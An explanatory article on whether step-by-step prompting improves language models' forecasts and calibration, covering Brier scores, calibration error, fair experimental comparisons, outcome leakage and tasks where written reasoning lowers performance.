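# Step-by-step prompting for forecasts and other judgements: does breaking a question into steps improve calibration?

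## Step-by-step prompting, judgement tasks and the measurement of calibration

Step-by-step prompting, or chain-of-thought prompting, means asking a language model to write out intermediate reasoning before it answers. The alternative is to ask for a direct answer, without written reasoning before it. The model produces text piece by piece, and what it has already written becomes part of the input for what it writes next, so it can use a subtotal it has just written down.

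Step-by-step prompting greatly raises language models' scores on arithmetic and logic. People also ask the models for forecasts, diagnoses and quality ratings, but the value of written steps for these tasks is in dispute. For forecasts, the dispute is largely about calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match observed frequencies. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen.

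### From worked examples to models that reason unasked

Researchers had trained models to write out solutions to math problems since at least 2017. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, got the same behaviour from the prompt alone. They put a few solved problems before the new one and included the working for each. In one example, Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3. An ordinary prompt gives only the answer, 11, while theirs first shows that 2 cans of 3 make 6 and that 5 + 6 = 11. The model then had to work out how many apples a cafeteria has if it starts with 23, uses 20 and buys 6 more. It answered 27 when the example gave only the answer, but when the example included the working, it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, which is correct.

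On GSM8K, a benchmark of math word problems, the worked examples more than doubled the scores of the largest models. They lowered the scores of small models, which wrote fluent but illogical steps. On problems that take a single step to solve, scores rose very little or fell.

Wei and colleagues also tested two explanations for why the steps help. To test whether extra text helps just by giving the model more computation, they had it print a row of dots as long as the equation would have been. To test whether the steps help by calling up relevant knowledge, they had it write the reasoning after the answer. Both variants scored about the same as no steps at all. In school arithmetic, then, the answer does draw on the steps written before it, although Wei and colleagues cautioned that a written chain only suggests how a model might have reached its answer.

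Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, replaced the worked examples with one sentence, "Let's think step by step". After the model wrote out its reasoning, they fed the question and the reasoning back in with a second prompt for the final answer. An OpenAI model's accuracy rose from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, a set of multi-step arithmetic problems, and from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, it fell from 68.8% to 64.6%. Many of the model's reasoning chains for the commonsense questions were still logically sound, and Kojima and colleagues took this as a sign of better reasoning "even when the task metrics do not directly reflect it". A sceptic could instead conclude that the prompt improved the text but not the answers.

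Telling a model to think step by step is now mostly redundant. Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *To CoT or Not to CoT?* that ChatGPT and Llama 3.1 already wrote out steps by default on reasoning problems, so anyone who wanted a direct answer had to ask for one. Developers have since trained reasoning models, which produce long reasoning before they answer whether or not the prompt asks for it. In the usual method, which Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) describe in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, the model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and training rewards the correct attempts. The reward is usually all or nothing, so a wrong answer earns the same whether the model was confident or cautious.

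Users can set how much these models reason. Some models have a thinking budget, which caps the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) the model may generate before it answers. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) compared forecasting models, running GPT-5 at low reasoning effort and Gemini 2.5 Flash with thinking switched off. A short reply from a current model may therefore follow a lot of reasoning.

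### One question, three ways of answering

In *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026) had a small OpenAI model, gpt-5-nano, forecast whether Frontier Group Holdings, the parent company of Frontier Airlines, would file for bankruptcy protection before May 1, 2026. The question came from the public forecasting platform Metaculus, and the model made its forecast on March 1 with the help of web searches.

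A direct answer would be a bare number, say 7%, and there is nothing more to read.

With free-form steps, the model writes out its reasoning before giving an answer. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) prints a typical prompt, which supplies summaries of news articles, tells the model to think step by step and reason about uncertainty, and asks for an answer and a confidence. The system that Reber and colleagues used is a little more structured, since it searches, picks out the important factors and then weighs them, but its output for Frontier is a fair example of this kind of reasoning. The output cited Frontier's Altman Z-score, a bankruptcy-risk score computed from a company's accounts, and the bankruptcy filing of a rival, Spirit Airlines. Frontier's score was 0.38, far inside the distress zone that begins at 1.8. Against these factors, the output cited $889 million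 of available liquidity and only $507 million of debt. The model made three estimates from three points of view, 8%, 8% and 46%, and settled on 10%.

This reads like an analyst's work, but parts of it are bad. The 46% is based on a bankruptcy rate of about 45.7% for airlines in similar distress, but that rate covers 24 months and the question covers two. If the risk is spread evenly, the rate for two months is about 5%.

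Another stage of the run contains a worse error. The model started from 46%, multiplied the odds by nine Bayes factors (each the probability of a piece of evidence if the company files for bankruptcy, divided by its probability if the company does not), and arrived at 7.8%. Two of the nine factors, under different names, were the absence of a bankruptcy filing as of May 1, 2026. The forecast was made on March 1, so the model had used the answer to the question as evidence, and counted it twice. Without those two factors, the other seven would have raised the probability to 83%. That figure is no better, because the seven count Frontier's cash twice and the trouble at rival airlines at least three times. The final forecast of 10% may still be sensible, but the written steps are poor grounds for thinking so.

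The third way is decomposition, in which the forecaster splits the question into sub-questions, answers each and combines the answers. One prompt that Reber and colleagues wrote to find out where forecasts would disagree uses a company's possible bankruptcy as its example, with sub-questions on its revenue and on whether the broader market is favourable. For Frontier, a model proposed asking whether the airline would keep enough cash and borrowing capacity through April to avoid a filing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 90% chance it will, and that the chance of a filing is 4% if it does and 50% if it does not. The overall chance of a filing is then 0.9 × 0.04 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 8.6%. In other systems a model combines the answers using its own judgement. Bosse and colleagues gave theirs the sub-forecasts and warned it not to anchor on them too much.

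### What makes a task one of judgement

The cafeteria problem and the Frontier question can both be worked through in a few lines, but only the lines for the cafeteria problem carry out a procedure that everyone accepts. Sprague and colleagues use this distinction to sort tasks, calling a problem symbolic if it has a grounding in a "natural, well agreed-upon formal system", as 12 × 4 has in arithmetic. Their example of a non-symbolic problem is where on a river one can hold a cup upright and catch water on a sunny day. Someone could formalise that with predicate logic or a physical simulation, but there is no natural or agreed way to do it.

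A judgement task means weighing incomplete evidence where no agreed formal procedure gives the answer. Forecasts are judgement tasks, as are most diagnoses and ratings of quality. A task can involve a formula and still require judgement. The Frontier run applied Bayes' rule without an arithmetical slip, but the problem was in the inputs, such as the factor of 5.25 for the Z-score, which no procedure supplied. Sprague and colleagues treat the distinction between formal and judgement tasks as a spectrum. In the middle they put murder mysteries in which the culprit is whoever had motive, means and opportunity. Applying that rule takes only logic, but deciding whether a suspect had a motive takes common sense.

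Bosse and colleagues offer a rougher test in their instructions for writing good forecasting questions. Two good forecasters should be able to differ by at least 20 percentage points without either being clearly wrong. A coin toss fails this test, and so does a question about a share price, because option prices already give about as good a forecast as anyone can make. Bosse and colleagues also distinguish research difficulty, which is how hard it is to get better information, from judgment difficulty, which is how hard it is to make a better prediction from the same information. Writing out steps without searching can only help with judgment difficulty, whereas a system that looks things up for each sub-question may do better because it finds better information.

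Judgement tasks are also harder to mark. Wei and colleagues read 50 chains of thought that ended in a correct answer and reported that all but two were sound. Nobody can check the Frontier forecast this way. If the company does not file, that will not prove the 10% forecast right or the 46% forecast wrong. Each question has only one outcome, and as Bosse and colleagues point out, telling a well-calibrated 70% from a badly calibrated 60% takes outcomes from many questions, so forecasts have to be marked on averages.

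### The Brier score and expected calibration error

The commonest average is the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome. For $N$ events, with $p_i$ the probability given to event $i$ and $y_i$ equal to 1 if it happened and 0 if it did not,

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - y_i)^2 .$$

Lower Brier scores are better, and zero is perfect. A forecaster who says 50% every time scores 0.25 whatever happens. Some writers flip the sign so that higher is better, as MacKay (2025) does in *Who has the best probabilities?*, an elementary introduction to the subject.

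The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that forecasters do best on average by stating what they believe. If someone believes the probability is $p$ and announces $q$, the expected score is $p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2$, which simplifies to $(q-p)^2 + p(1-p)$. Only the first term depends on $q$, and it is zero when $q = p$. Announcing a number more cautious or more extreme than one's belief therefore worsens the expected score by the square of the difference.

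Expected calibration error looks at calibration alone. It sorts answers into bins of similar confidence and, in each bin, compares the average confidence with the share of answers that were correct:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b}\frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(b) - \text{conf}(b)\bigr| ,$$

where $n_b$ is the number of answers in bin $b$. If a model is 90% confident in a hundred answers and gets 80 right, its expected calibration error is 0.10. For a plain yes-or-no forecast one can put the stated probability in place of the confidence and the frequency of the event in place of the accuracy.

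The Brier score mixes calibration with something else, and it is possible to take the mixture apart. Bosse and colleagues use ten bins. Write $f_k$ for the mean forecast in bin $k$, $o_k$ for the share of its events that happened, $n_k$ for the number of events in it and $\bar{o}$ for the share of all events that happened. Then

$$\text{Brier} = \text{calibration error} - \text{refinement} + \text{uncertainty} ,$$

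where

$$\text{calibration error} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}\,(f_k - o_k)^2 ,$$

$$\text{refinement} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}\,(o_k - \bar{o})^2 ,$$

$$\text{uncertainty} = \bar{o}\,(1 - \bar{o}) .$$

The proof assumes that every forecast in a bin equals $f_k$. The average squared error in that bin is then $(f_k - o_k)^2 + o_k(1-o_k)$, for the same reason as in the expected score above. Averaged over the bins, $o_k(1-o_k)$ equals $\bar{o}(1-\bar{o})$ minus the spread of the $o_k$ around $\bar{o}$, which is the refinement. If the forecasts within a bin differ slightly, the equation is only approximate.

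Calibration error is the penalty for probabilities that do not match observed frequencies. Refinement is the credit for sorting events into groups with different outcome rates, so it measures discrimination, the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to those that do not. Uncertainty depends only on the events, so forecasters cannot change it.

### Three forecasters

Three forecasters predict the same ten events, five of which will happen. Forecaster A gives every event a 50% chance. Forecaster B gives five events a 90% chance, and four of them happen. B gives the other five a 10% chance, and one of them happens. Forecaster C divides the events into the same two groups as B but gives them chances of 99% and 1%.

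| Forecaster | Calibration error | Refinement | Uncertainty | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (50%) | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| B (90% and 10%) | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| C (99% and 1%) | 0.036 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.196 | 0.19 |

B's events happened 80% of the time in one group and 20% in the other. The forecasts are off by 0.1 in both groups, which squares to 0.01, and each group's rate is 0.3 from the overall rate of one half, which squares to 0.09. B's score is therefore 0.01 − 0.09 + 0.25 = 0.17. C looks more certain than B but knows no more, and scores worse. If B had said 80% and 20%, the calibration error would have been zero and the score would have been 0.16, the best possible for anyone who sorts these events into the same two groups.

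Expected calibration error alone would rank A first. A is perfectly calibrated but useless, because its forecasts are the same for events that happen and events that do not. A measure of discrimination, such as the AUROC used by Sarfati and colleagues, detects this. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct prediction has higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with 0.5 for coin-flipping and 1 for perfect sorting. When AUROC instead compares events that happened with events that did not, counting ties as half, A scores 0.5 and B and C each score 0.8. B and C tie because AUROC depends only on the order of the probabilities, so stretching the scale does not change it.

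C's ranking depends on the scoring rule. The Brier score still puts C ahead of A, but the logarithmic score puts C last, with an average penalty of 0.93, compared with 0.69 for A and 0.54 for B. The logarithmic score takes the logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened, so, as MacKay explains, it penalises wrong forecasts near 0% and 100% much more heavily. Two such forecasts, one at each extreme, are enough to make C score worse than someone who says 50% to everything.

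The pattern also appears in real forecasts, though less clearly. On Bosse and colleagues' 1,499 questions, GPT-5 Mini had slightly less calibration error than the larger GPT-5 (0.015 against 0.018), but it also had less refinement (0.067 against 0.076) and a worse Brier score (0.155 against 0.149). *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) reports a related result using a different split, into bias, information and noise. Among models trained with different scoring rules as their reward, one had the largest gain from reduced bias and another the largest gain from information, and similar improvements in the overall Brier score could come from either.

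Brier scores from different question sets are not directly comparable, because the uncertainty term depends on the share of events that happen. About 29% of the questions in Bosse and colleagues' set resolved yes, so always forecasting 29% would have scored about 0.21 there, while always forecasting the base rate would have scored 0.25 on the ten events above. Scores also depend on how hard the questions are. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) compares a score of 0.135 for OpenAI's o3 model with human scores of 0.149 and 0.121 from two other sets, but warns that such figures permit only a broad comparison. A fair test of written steps has to give the same model the same questions with and without the steps.

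### Two hypotheses about the written steps

One hypothesis is that the steps improve the probability. A probability based on the base rate (how often similar events have happened before), the two months the question covers and the balance of cash against debt should be closer to the truth than one given immediately. If so, steps should increase discrimination, and refinement and AUROC should rise, as they do between A and B.

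The improvement could also be in calibration alone, as between C and B. This would be a real gain, worth 0.026 in the example, but anyone with a record of C's past forecasts could achieve it by using a formula to shrink 99% to 90%, without reasoning about any particular event. Higher refinement is much better evidence that the reasoning had an effect, because rescaling the old numbers cannot produce it.

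The rival hypothesis is that the steps change only how the answer is presented, and that the model would have given much the same number without them. Sarfati and colleagues found something close to this in a model trained for forecasting, whose answer and confidence were largely fixed before it wrote any reasoning. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025) is also sceptical that prompt wording can improve forecasts much.

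If this hypothesis is right, discrimination should not change. Calibration should either stay the same or get worse, as it does between B and C. It could get worse because a page of argument can make an extreme number seem justified, and because reasoning can concentrate a model's probability on fewer answers, an effect known as sharpening.

An unchanged Brier score does not show that reasoning changes only how a model presents its forecasts. After reasoning, a model might sort events better but also overstate its confidence, and the two effects could cancel out. For example, if refinement rose from 0.09 to 0.11 and calibration error from 0.01 to 0.03, the score would stay at 0.17 despite a real gain in knowledge.

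## How a step-by-step answer is compared fairly with a direct one

A fair comparison gives the same model the same questions and changes one part of the method at a time. The system that forecast Frontier's bankruptcy wrote out steps, but it also searched the web and made three separate estimates before giving a final forecast of 10%. If a bare prompt had given 7%, the difference could have come from the reasoning, the search results or the repeated estimates.

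### Keeping the direct answer direct

A model told to answer immediately may reason first anyway. Sprague and colleagues told models to "immediately generate the answer" and then measured how far into each reply the answer appeared, to catch any that explained first. The output format can also enforce a direct answer. *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026) tested models on small formal problems, such as whether a list of bits has more ones than zeros. Its direct-answer form had only a true-or-false field, and its step-by-step form added a text field before it.

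Neither precaution controls for the reasoning a reasoning model does before its visible reply. In the same experiments, GPT-5.2 could run with reasoning switched off, but Gemini 2.5 Pro needed a thinking budget of at least 128 tokens. That is enough to recall a base rate and adjust it, so a test on such a model compares a little reasoning with a lot. Even if adding "think step by step" makes no difference to a reasoning model's answers, the reasoning it already does may still improve them.

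Taking the direct answers from an older model without reasoning introduces other differences between the models. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) points out that a Brier score depends on when a model's training data ends as well as on its ability, so a stronger model can score worse because its knowledge is older. It is better to use a forced answer, which a reasoning model gives when its reasoning is left empty. This method is still imperfect, because a model trained to reason first may be unusually bad at answering directly.

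### Matching the computation

A direct forecast takes a few tokens and a reasoned one may take thousands. Sprague and colleagues wrote that "a truly fair comparison" would match the computation, for example by combining the answers to several prompts. For forecasts this is a strong rival, because averaging improves the Brier score even when no single answer gets better. If a model gives $K$ forecasts $p_1, \dots, p_K$ for the same event, with mean $\bar{p}$, then

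$$(\bar{p}-y)^2 = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(p_k-y)^2 - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(p_k-\bar{p})^2 .$$

The last term, the spread of the forecasts, cannot be negative, so the averaged forecast never scores worse than the individual forecasts do on average. If a model gives forecasts of 60% and 80% and the event happens, the squared errors are 0.16 and 0.04, with a mean of 0.10. The averaged forecast of 70% has a squared error of 0.09.

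If the runs are independent and each has variance $\sigma^2$, averaging $K$ of them lowers the expected squared error by $\sigma^2(1-1/K)$ compared with a single run. Averaging ten runs therefore achieves 90% of the maximum possible reduction from averaging.

Averaging repeated forecasts can improve accuracy a lot. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) built a system that forecasts a question together with logically related ones, such as its opposite, and then uses a small trained model to reconcile the answers. It improved the Brier score of a GPT-5.1 forecaster by 9.3%, from 0.152 to 0.138. Because the system runs the forecaster many times, they also tried averaging ten runs on the original question, which improved the score by 6.6%. Without this control, the full improvement would have been attributed to reconciliation, though repetition alone could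 achieve about 70% of it. By the formula above, the improvement from averaging implies that repeated runs on the same question had a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points. Those runs included web searches, so some of the spread came from finding different pages. Direct answers without search may vary less and so gain less from averaging.

The way forecasts are combined also matters. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a forecasting system built at the investment firm Bridgewater. It reports that a language model asked to read several forecasts and produce a final one did substantially worse than the plain average of those forecasts, because it gave too much weight to outliers.

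There is no single correct value for $K$, the number of direct runs. *Deep Reasoning in General Purpose Agents via Structured Meta-Cognition* (2026) sets it by dividing the new method's average token use by the baseline's and rounding up. On one benchmark this gave three runs, and a majority vote over them raised the baseline from 0.313 to 0.337, compared with 0.346 for the new method. For forecasts, the ratio depends on whether input tokens are counted. Suppose the model reads 10,000 tokens of news and then writes either 1,000 tokens of reasoning or a 5-token answer. One reasoned answer uses as many tokens as about 200 direct ones if only output is counted, but only about 1.1 if input is counted too. The choice matters less than this gap suggests, because there is little left to gain after ten or twenty runs. The easiest approach is to plot the score against the number of runs and see where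 it levels off.

Giving both prompts the same output limit is a bad way to match them, because a step-by-step answer can score badly simply for being cut off. *The Coupling Tax* (2026) tested a small Qwen model on math problems. When the limit cut off the model's reasoning, the text rarely contained an answer, and without a method for recovering one, accuracy fell below 6%.

Giving both methods the same token budget can change which one does better, even in mathematics, where written steps help most. In *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (2025), reasoning models did better on most benchmarks when token budgets were low if they skipped their thinking, answered several times in parallel and kept the most confident answer. Forecasters cannot assume that the most confident answer is right, but they can average the parallel answers instead.

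### Giving both sides the same evidence

Search improves forecasts more than most changes of prompt do. Alur and colleagues tested their forecaster on the 76 questions in the ForecastBench benchmark that came from prediction markets, with and without search and with and without the current market price. The Brier score was 0.116 with neither, 0.103 with the price, 0.085 with search and 0.075 with both. On the full benchmark, search improved the score from 0.123 to 0.114. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast-Dojo*, found that research tools helped all twelve models they tested.

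Breaking a question into steps usually means doing extra searches too. When Bosse and colleagues tested sub-questions, the forecasts that used them also drew on additional research, collected two days after the rest. The score improved by 0.009, as much as Alur and colleagues gained from search on the full benchmark. The question sets differ, so the match is a coincidence, but Alur and colleagues' finding shows that better evidence alone could account for a gain of that size.

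Reasoning traces can also contain evidence, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of the reasoning. When Yuan and colleagues removed the traces from what their reconciling model read, its improvement shrank from 9.3% to 2.7%. But the traces included what the forecaster had found on the web, so the drop could come from losing that information, the reasoning, or both.

The remedy is to gather the evidence first and keep it fixed. Bosse and colleagues did this for their main comparison of models. An agent researched each question on the live web, and then a single call to a model turned the saved research into a probability. This let them test a model released weeks later on the same research, with the original date in its prompt. Researchers could also give the same saved research to a direct prompt and a step-by-step prompt, so that the search could not explain any difference between their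 scores.

### Leaked outcomes

Most tests use questions that have already resolved, because waiting for new ones takes months, but the model may have some way of knowing the outcomes. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) show in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that the question alone can reveal the outcome. If a question asked in 2025 about whether Queen Elizabeth will live to 100 has already resolved, the answer must be no, because she would have turned 100 in 2026. At least 3.8% of the questions in one well-known set had resolved early in this way and needed no forecasting. Published training cutoffs are also not fully reliable, so Paleka and colleagues advise leaving a margin of a few months.

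Date filters on search engines fail much more often. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) searched Google for 393 resolved questions, limiting results to pages dated before each question opened. For 71% of the questions, at least one page contained major information from after that date, and for 41%, at least one page gave the answer outright. One page tracking North Korean missiles was dated 2017 but listed launches up to 2023. On 93 questions where a page revealed the answer, a model's Brier score was 0.242 when it read only pages without leaks and 0.108 when it read the pages that leaked most.

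Careful filtering removes most of this leakage. Alur and colleagues estimated that 1.65% of their search results still leaked, and *OracleProto* (2026), a forecasting benchmark, reports leaks in 1.37% of 10,000 results. But these rates are per result, and a step-by-step system may read many more results. At a rate of 1.37%, if leaks were independent, a forecaster reading ten results would have a 13% chance of seeing at least one leak, and one reading fifty would have a 50% chance. Real leaks probably cluster on certain questions, which would make the difference smaller, but the system that searches more still has the advantage.

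A leak that reaches both prompts can also distort the comparison, because the model may make better use of it with one prompt than with the other. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, model a leak as pulling the forecast a fraction $w$ of the way from the honest forecast to the outcome. This multiplies the error by $1-w$ and the Brier score by $(1-w)^2$. Suppose the honest score is 0.20 with either prompt, and that writing steps helps the model recall more of what it saw in training, so that $w$ is 0.5 with steps and 0.3 without. The scores would then be 0.050 with steps and 0.098 without. The steps would appear to improve the score by 0.048, a very large effect in this field, without improving any honest forecast.

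The usual check for memorised outcomes compares a model's scores on questions from before and after its training cutoff. Zhang and Stadie show that this comparison cannot establish whether the model memorised the outcomes. Four of five leading models did better on the older questions in a set where every question had resolved after their cutoffs, so none could have memorised an outcome. Models know more about the period near their cutoff. Testing for memorisation therefore requires looking for a sudden change in scores at a known cutoff, or comparing the model with another that cannot have seen the outcomes. It is best to collect the forecasts before anyone knows the outcomes.

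### Missing answers

Some replies contain no usable probability because the model refuses, runs out of room or ignores the format. If this happens more often with one prompt, the effect on the score can be mistaken for a difference in judgement. Ye and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol a notebook of its earlier conclusions, and its score improved from 0.554 to 0.546 (on a version of the Brier score for questions with several options, where lower is better). Its unusable answers also fell from 4.49% to 0.53%, and Ye and colleagues scored each unusable answer as if the model had given every option the same chance. Where the model produced a usable forecast both with and without the notebook, the notebook made the score worse by 0.001, so the apparent gain came from the drop in unusable answers.

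Dropping the missing answers causes a different problem, because if a model refuses the hard questions, the comparison covers only the easy ones. In Li, Li and Cong (2026), *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave a usable forecast for 1,152 recent questions, while most of the other models gave one for 1,502. Li and colleagues therefore compared two models only on questions that both had answered, which ensures that both are scored on the same questions but doesn't remove this problem. A careful experimenter reports the failure rate for each prompt and scores the results both with and without the missing answers.

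### Agreement with the crowd

For questions that have not resolved, some benchmarks score a forecast by how close it is to the human crowd's forecast. This rewards agreement rather than accuracy. Suppose the crowd forecasts 60% and the real chance is 80%. A model that copies the crowd gets a perfect score, while one that forecasts 80% is penalized 0.04. When the forecasts are scored against outcomes instead, the expected Brier scores are 0.20 for the copy and 0.16 for the 80% forecast, where lower is better.

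Step-by-step answers could easily do well on such a test for the wrong reason, because a model that writes out its reasoning may look up or remember the market price and move its forecast towards it. Alur and colleagues noted that the best language-model forecaster in an earlier ForecastBench study scored 0.109 on market questions, where lower is better, and would have scored 0.096 by repeating the price in its prompt.

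Paleka and colleagues suggest openly giving the model the crowd's forecast and measuring how much the model improves on it when both are scored against real outcomes. Ye and colleagues caution that market traders may know things missing from the model's news archive, so a model that falls short of a market target has not necessarily reasoned badly.

### Calibration, rescaling and the base rate

Expected calibration error alone cannot decide the comparison, because a worse forecaster can have a lower error, as the one who always said 50% did against two better ones. Paleka and colleagues give a more natural example, in which one of 100 cardinals in a conclave becomes pope. A forecaster who gives each cardinal 1% has a calibration error of zero. A better-informed forecaster gives 10% to each of five favourites, including the eventual winner, and 0.5% to each of the rest. This second forecaster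 has a higher calibration error, about 0.01, but a better Brier score, 0.0085 compared with 0.0099.

Written steps can also improve calibration error while worsening the Brier score, so reporting calibration error alone can make them look successful. In Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), *CHAIN*, step-by-step prompting improved GPT-4o-mini's expected calibration error on questions from the prediction market Polymarket from 0.200 to 0.174, but worsened its Brier score from 0.232 to 0.249.

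When steps do improve calibration, a formula might have done the same job. Platt scaling, a standard correction, replaces a forecast $p$ with $q$, where

$$\log\frac{q}{1-q} = a + b\,\log\frac{p}{1-p},$$

and chooses $a$ and $b$ to fit past outcomes. A value of $b$ above 1 pushes forecasts towards 0% and 100%, which helps models that hedge, as Alur and colleagues found theirs did. A value below 1 pulls them in. With $a = 0$ and $b = 0.30$, for example, 99% becomes 80% and 1% becomes 20%.

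As long as $b$ is positive, rescaling keeps the forecasts in the same order, so AUROC doesn't change. A useful control is therefore to fit the rescaling separately for the direct and step-by-step forecasts, on questions outside the test, and then compare them again. If the step-by-step forecasts no longer do better, their advantage was only in calibration.

Rescaling can also fail. In Yuan and colleagues' test it made the Brier score 1.7% worse, so a lead that remains after rescaling may only mean that the correction fitted badly. A lead in AUROC is more convincing. Scoring a constant forecast at the base rate also helps. Li and colleagues found that four Claude models, given only the text of each question, beat that constant by just 0.024 to 0.033, so a prompt is unlikely to look impressive against this baseline.

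### A cleaner experiment

An experiment that separates steps, computation and evidence needs one model whose reasoning can be switched off completely, and questions whose outcomes nobody knows yet. Researchers would save two sets of evidence on the same day, a basic one and a larger one that adds whatever searches on the sub-questions turn up. The model would then forecast every question in each of these ways, without further searches:

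| Condition | Written steps | Forecasts averaged | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single direct | None | 1 | Basic |
| Averaged direct | None | 10 or more | Basic |
| Averaged step-by-step | Free-form | 10 | Basic |
| Averaged decomposition | Sub-questions | 10 | Basic |
| Averaged direct, more evidence | None | 10 or more | Larger |
| Averaged decomposition, more evidence | Sub-questions | 10 | Larger |

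Comparing a single direct forecast with an average of several measures the effect of repetition. Comparing averaged direct forecasts with averaged step-by-step ones measures the effect of the steps, provided the researchers keep adding direct forecasts until both methods use the same amount of computation or the score stops improving. The two averaged direct conditions differ only in the evidence they use. Step-by-step forecasts should beat direct forecasts that use the same evidence. If they do better only when they alone have the larger set of evidence, the improvement comes from the searches.

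A fair comparison should test step-by-step and direct answers on the same questions, score them against real outcomes, and give a confidence interval for the paired difference in Brier score. It should also report calibration error, refinement and AUROC, before and after rescaling, and the share of unusable answers. It needs enough questions to detect a difference of about 0.01, since several of the effects above are no bigger than that.

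## Which judgement tasks gain from written steps

The main explanation for why written steps help is that they let a model carry out operations one at a time and store the results. *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models* (2022) compares them to the notebook a person uses for a calculation too long to do in their head. If this is right, written steps should help more when there is more to work out. A model adding up a bill needs the subtotal from each line to calculate the next. In forecasting whether a coalition government will last the winter, it can write that the partners disagree about the budget, but this only adds another consideration to weigh.

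Sprague and colleagues tested this explanation by separating planning, which turns a question into a formal specification, from execution, which computes the answer. In one problem, Courtney says there were 48 people and Kelly says Courtney overstated the number by 20%. Planning produces an equation such as 1.2x = 48, and execution finds that x is 40. The models wrote their plans as Python programs for arithmetic and as formal logic statements for logic puzzles. In the three conditions, the models answered directly from the plan, worked through it in writing, or had a conventional program run it.

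For many models and datasets, most of the improvement over a direct answer came from working through the plan rather than from having one, and in most cases the conventional program did better still. Sprague and colleagues call written steps a "poor (but universal) approximation" to such programs. Software usually helps more than written steps on the tasks where steps help most. This is discouraging for judgement tasks, because when no software can do the job, there may be little for the steps to execute.

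### The evidence up to 2024

Sprague and colleagues also reviewed 4,642 papers from three 2024 conferences and found 110 that compared step-by-step answers with direct ones, in 1,218 experiments. Steps raised scores by an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks such as sorting words, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On all other tasks, the average score was 56.8 with steps and 56.1 without. Sprague and colleagues did not count this 0.7-point difference as a success, because the steps used more computation. The difference may also be inflated, since researchers are more likely to publish a prompt that works.

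They then tested 14 models on 20 datasets. The gains reached 66.9 points on the GSM8K word problems. On 13 datasets that test knowledge, common sense and everyday reasoning, only 59 of the 182 model-dataset pairs showed a statistically significant gain, and 26 of those were on two versions of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. On MMLU, up to 95% of the total gain came from questions where an equals sign appeared in the question or in the model's output. This sorting is crude because the model writes some of those equals signs itself, but it picks out the questions where the model had something to calculate.

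Written steps helped with some tasks outside mathematics and logic. Ten of the 14 models improved on StrategyQA, which asks questions like whether Aristotle used a laptop, and six improved on the MuSR murder mysteries. Both tests use questions designed to take several steps. In the published papers, steps also helped with arguments about civil procedure and a set of moral scenarios. Each moral question asks for two verdicts and then the option that matches both, so the steps may have improved the matching rather than the moral judgement. Other gains are harder to explain. Steps improved ratings of dialogues in one private dataset, although they did not help with essay scoring in other papers. They also helped when models had to state their confidence.

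After seeing a gain, a researcher could find some logic in almost any task, so the explanation is testable only if someone classifies the tasks before seeing the results. These scores also count right answers and ignore probabilities. A model that is 60% sure of a correct answer gets the same credit as one that is 95% sure, so a prompt could leave accuracy unchanged and still make calibration better or worse.

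### Tasks where thinking makes people worse

Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, did choose their tasks in advance. They took six from psychology in which people do worse when they think in words, and predicted that models would share the problem in three of them:

- **Artificial grammar.** The model sees 15 strings of letters that follow a hidden pattern and decides whether a new string follows it too. People often recognise such patterns without being able to describe them.
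- **Faces.** The model sees a face and picks the same person from five pictures that all fit the same verbal description.
- **Vehicles with exceptions.** The model learns labels for ten vehicles over repeated passes, with feedback. One feature predicts the label 80% of the time, while the licence plate identifies each vehicle exactly.

The researchers expected models not to share people's difficulties with the other three tasks. The first is to judge whether two statements contradict each other, which is hard for people without training in logic. The second is to estimate how much water a glass needs for the water to reach the rim at the same tilt as in another glass, which people judge better by imagining the movement. The third is to choose the best of four apartments from a list of more good and bad points than people can hold in memory.

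| Task | GPT-4o, direct | GPT-4o, steps | Claude 3 Opus, direct | Claude 3 Opus, steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial grammar | 87.5% | 64.4% | 70.7% | 62.7% |
| Faces | 64.0% | 51.2% | 44.0% | 29.6% |
| Vehicles (passes needed, fewer is better) | 2.9 | 12.5 | 2.4 | 5.5 |
| Contradictions (largest set) | 53.2% | 93.9% | 62.7% | 58.8% |
| Water glasses | 38% | 40% | 42% | 38% |
| Apartments (clearest choices) | 80% | 87% | 72% | 84% |

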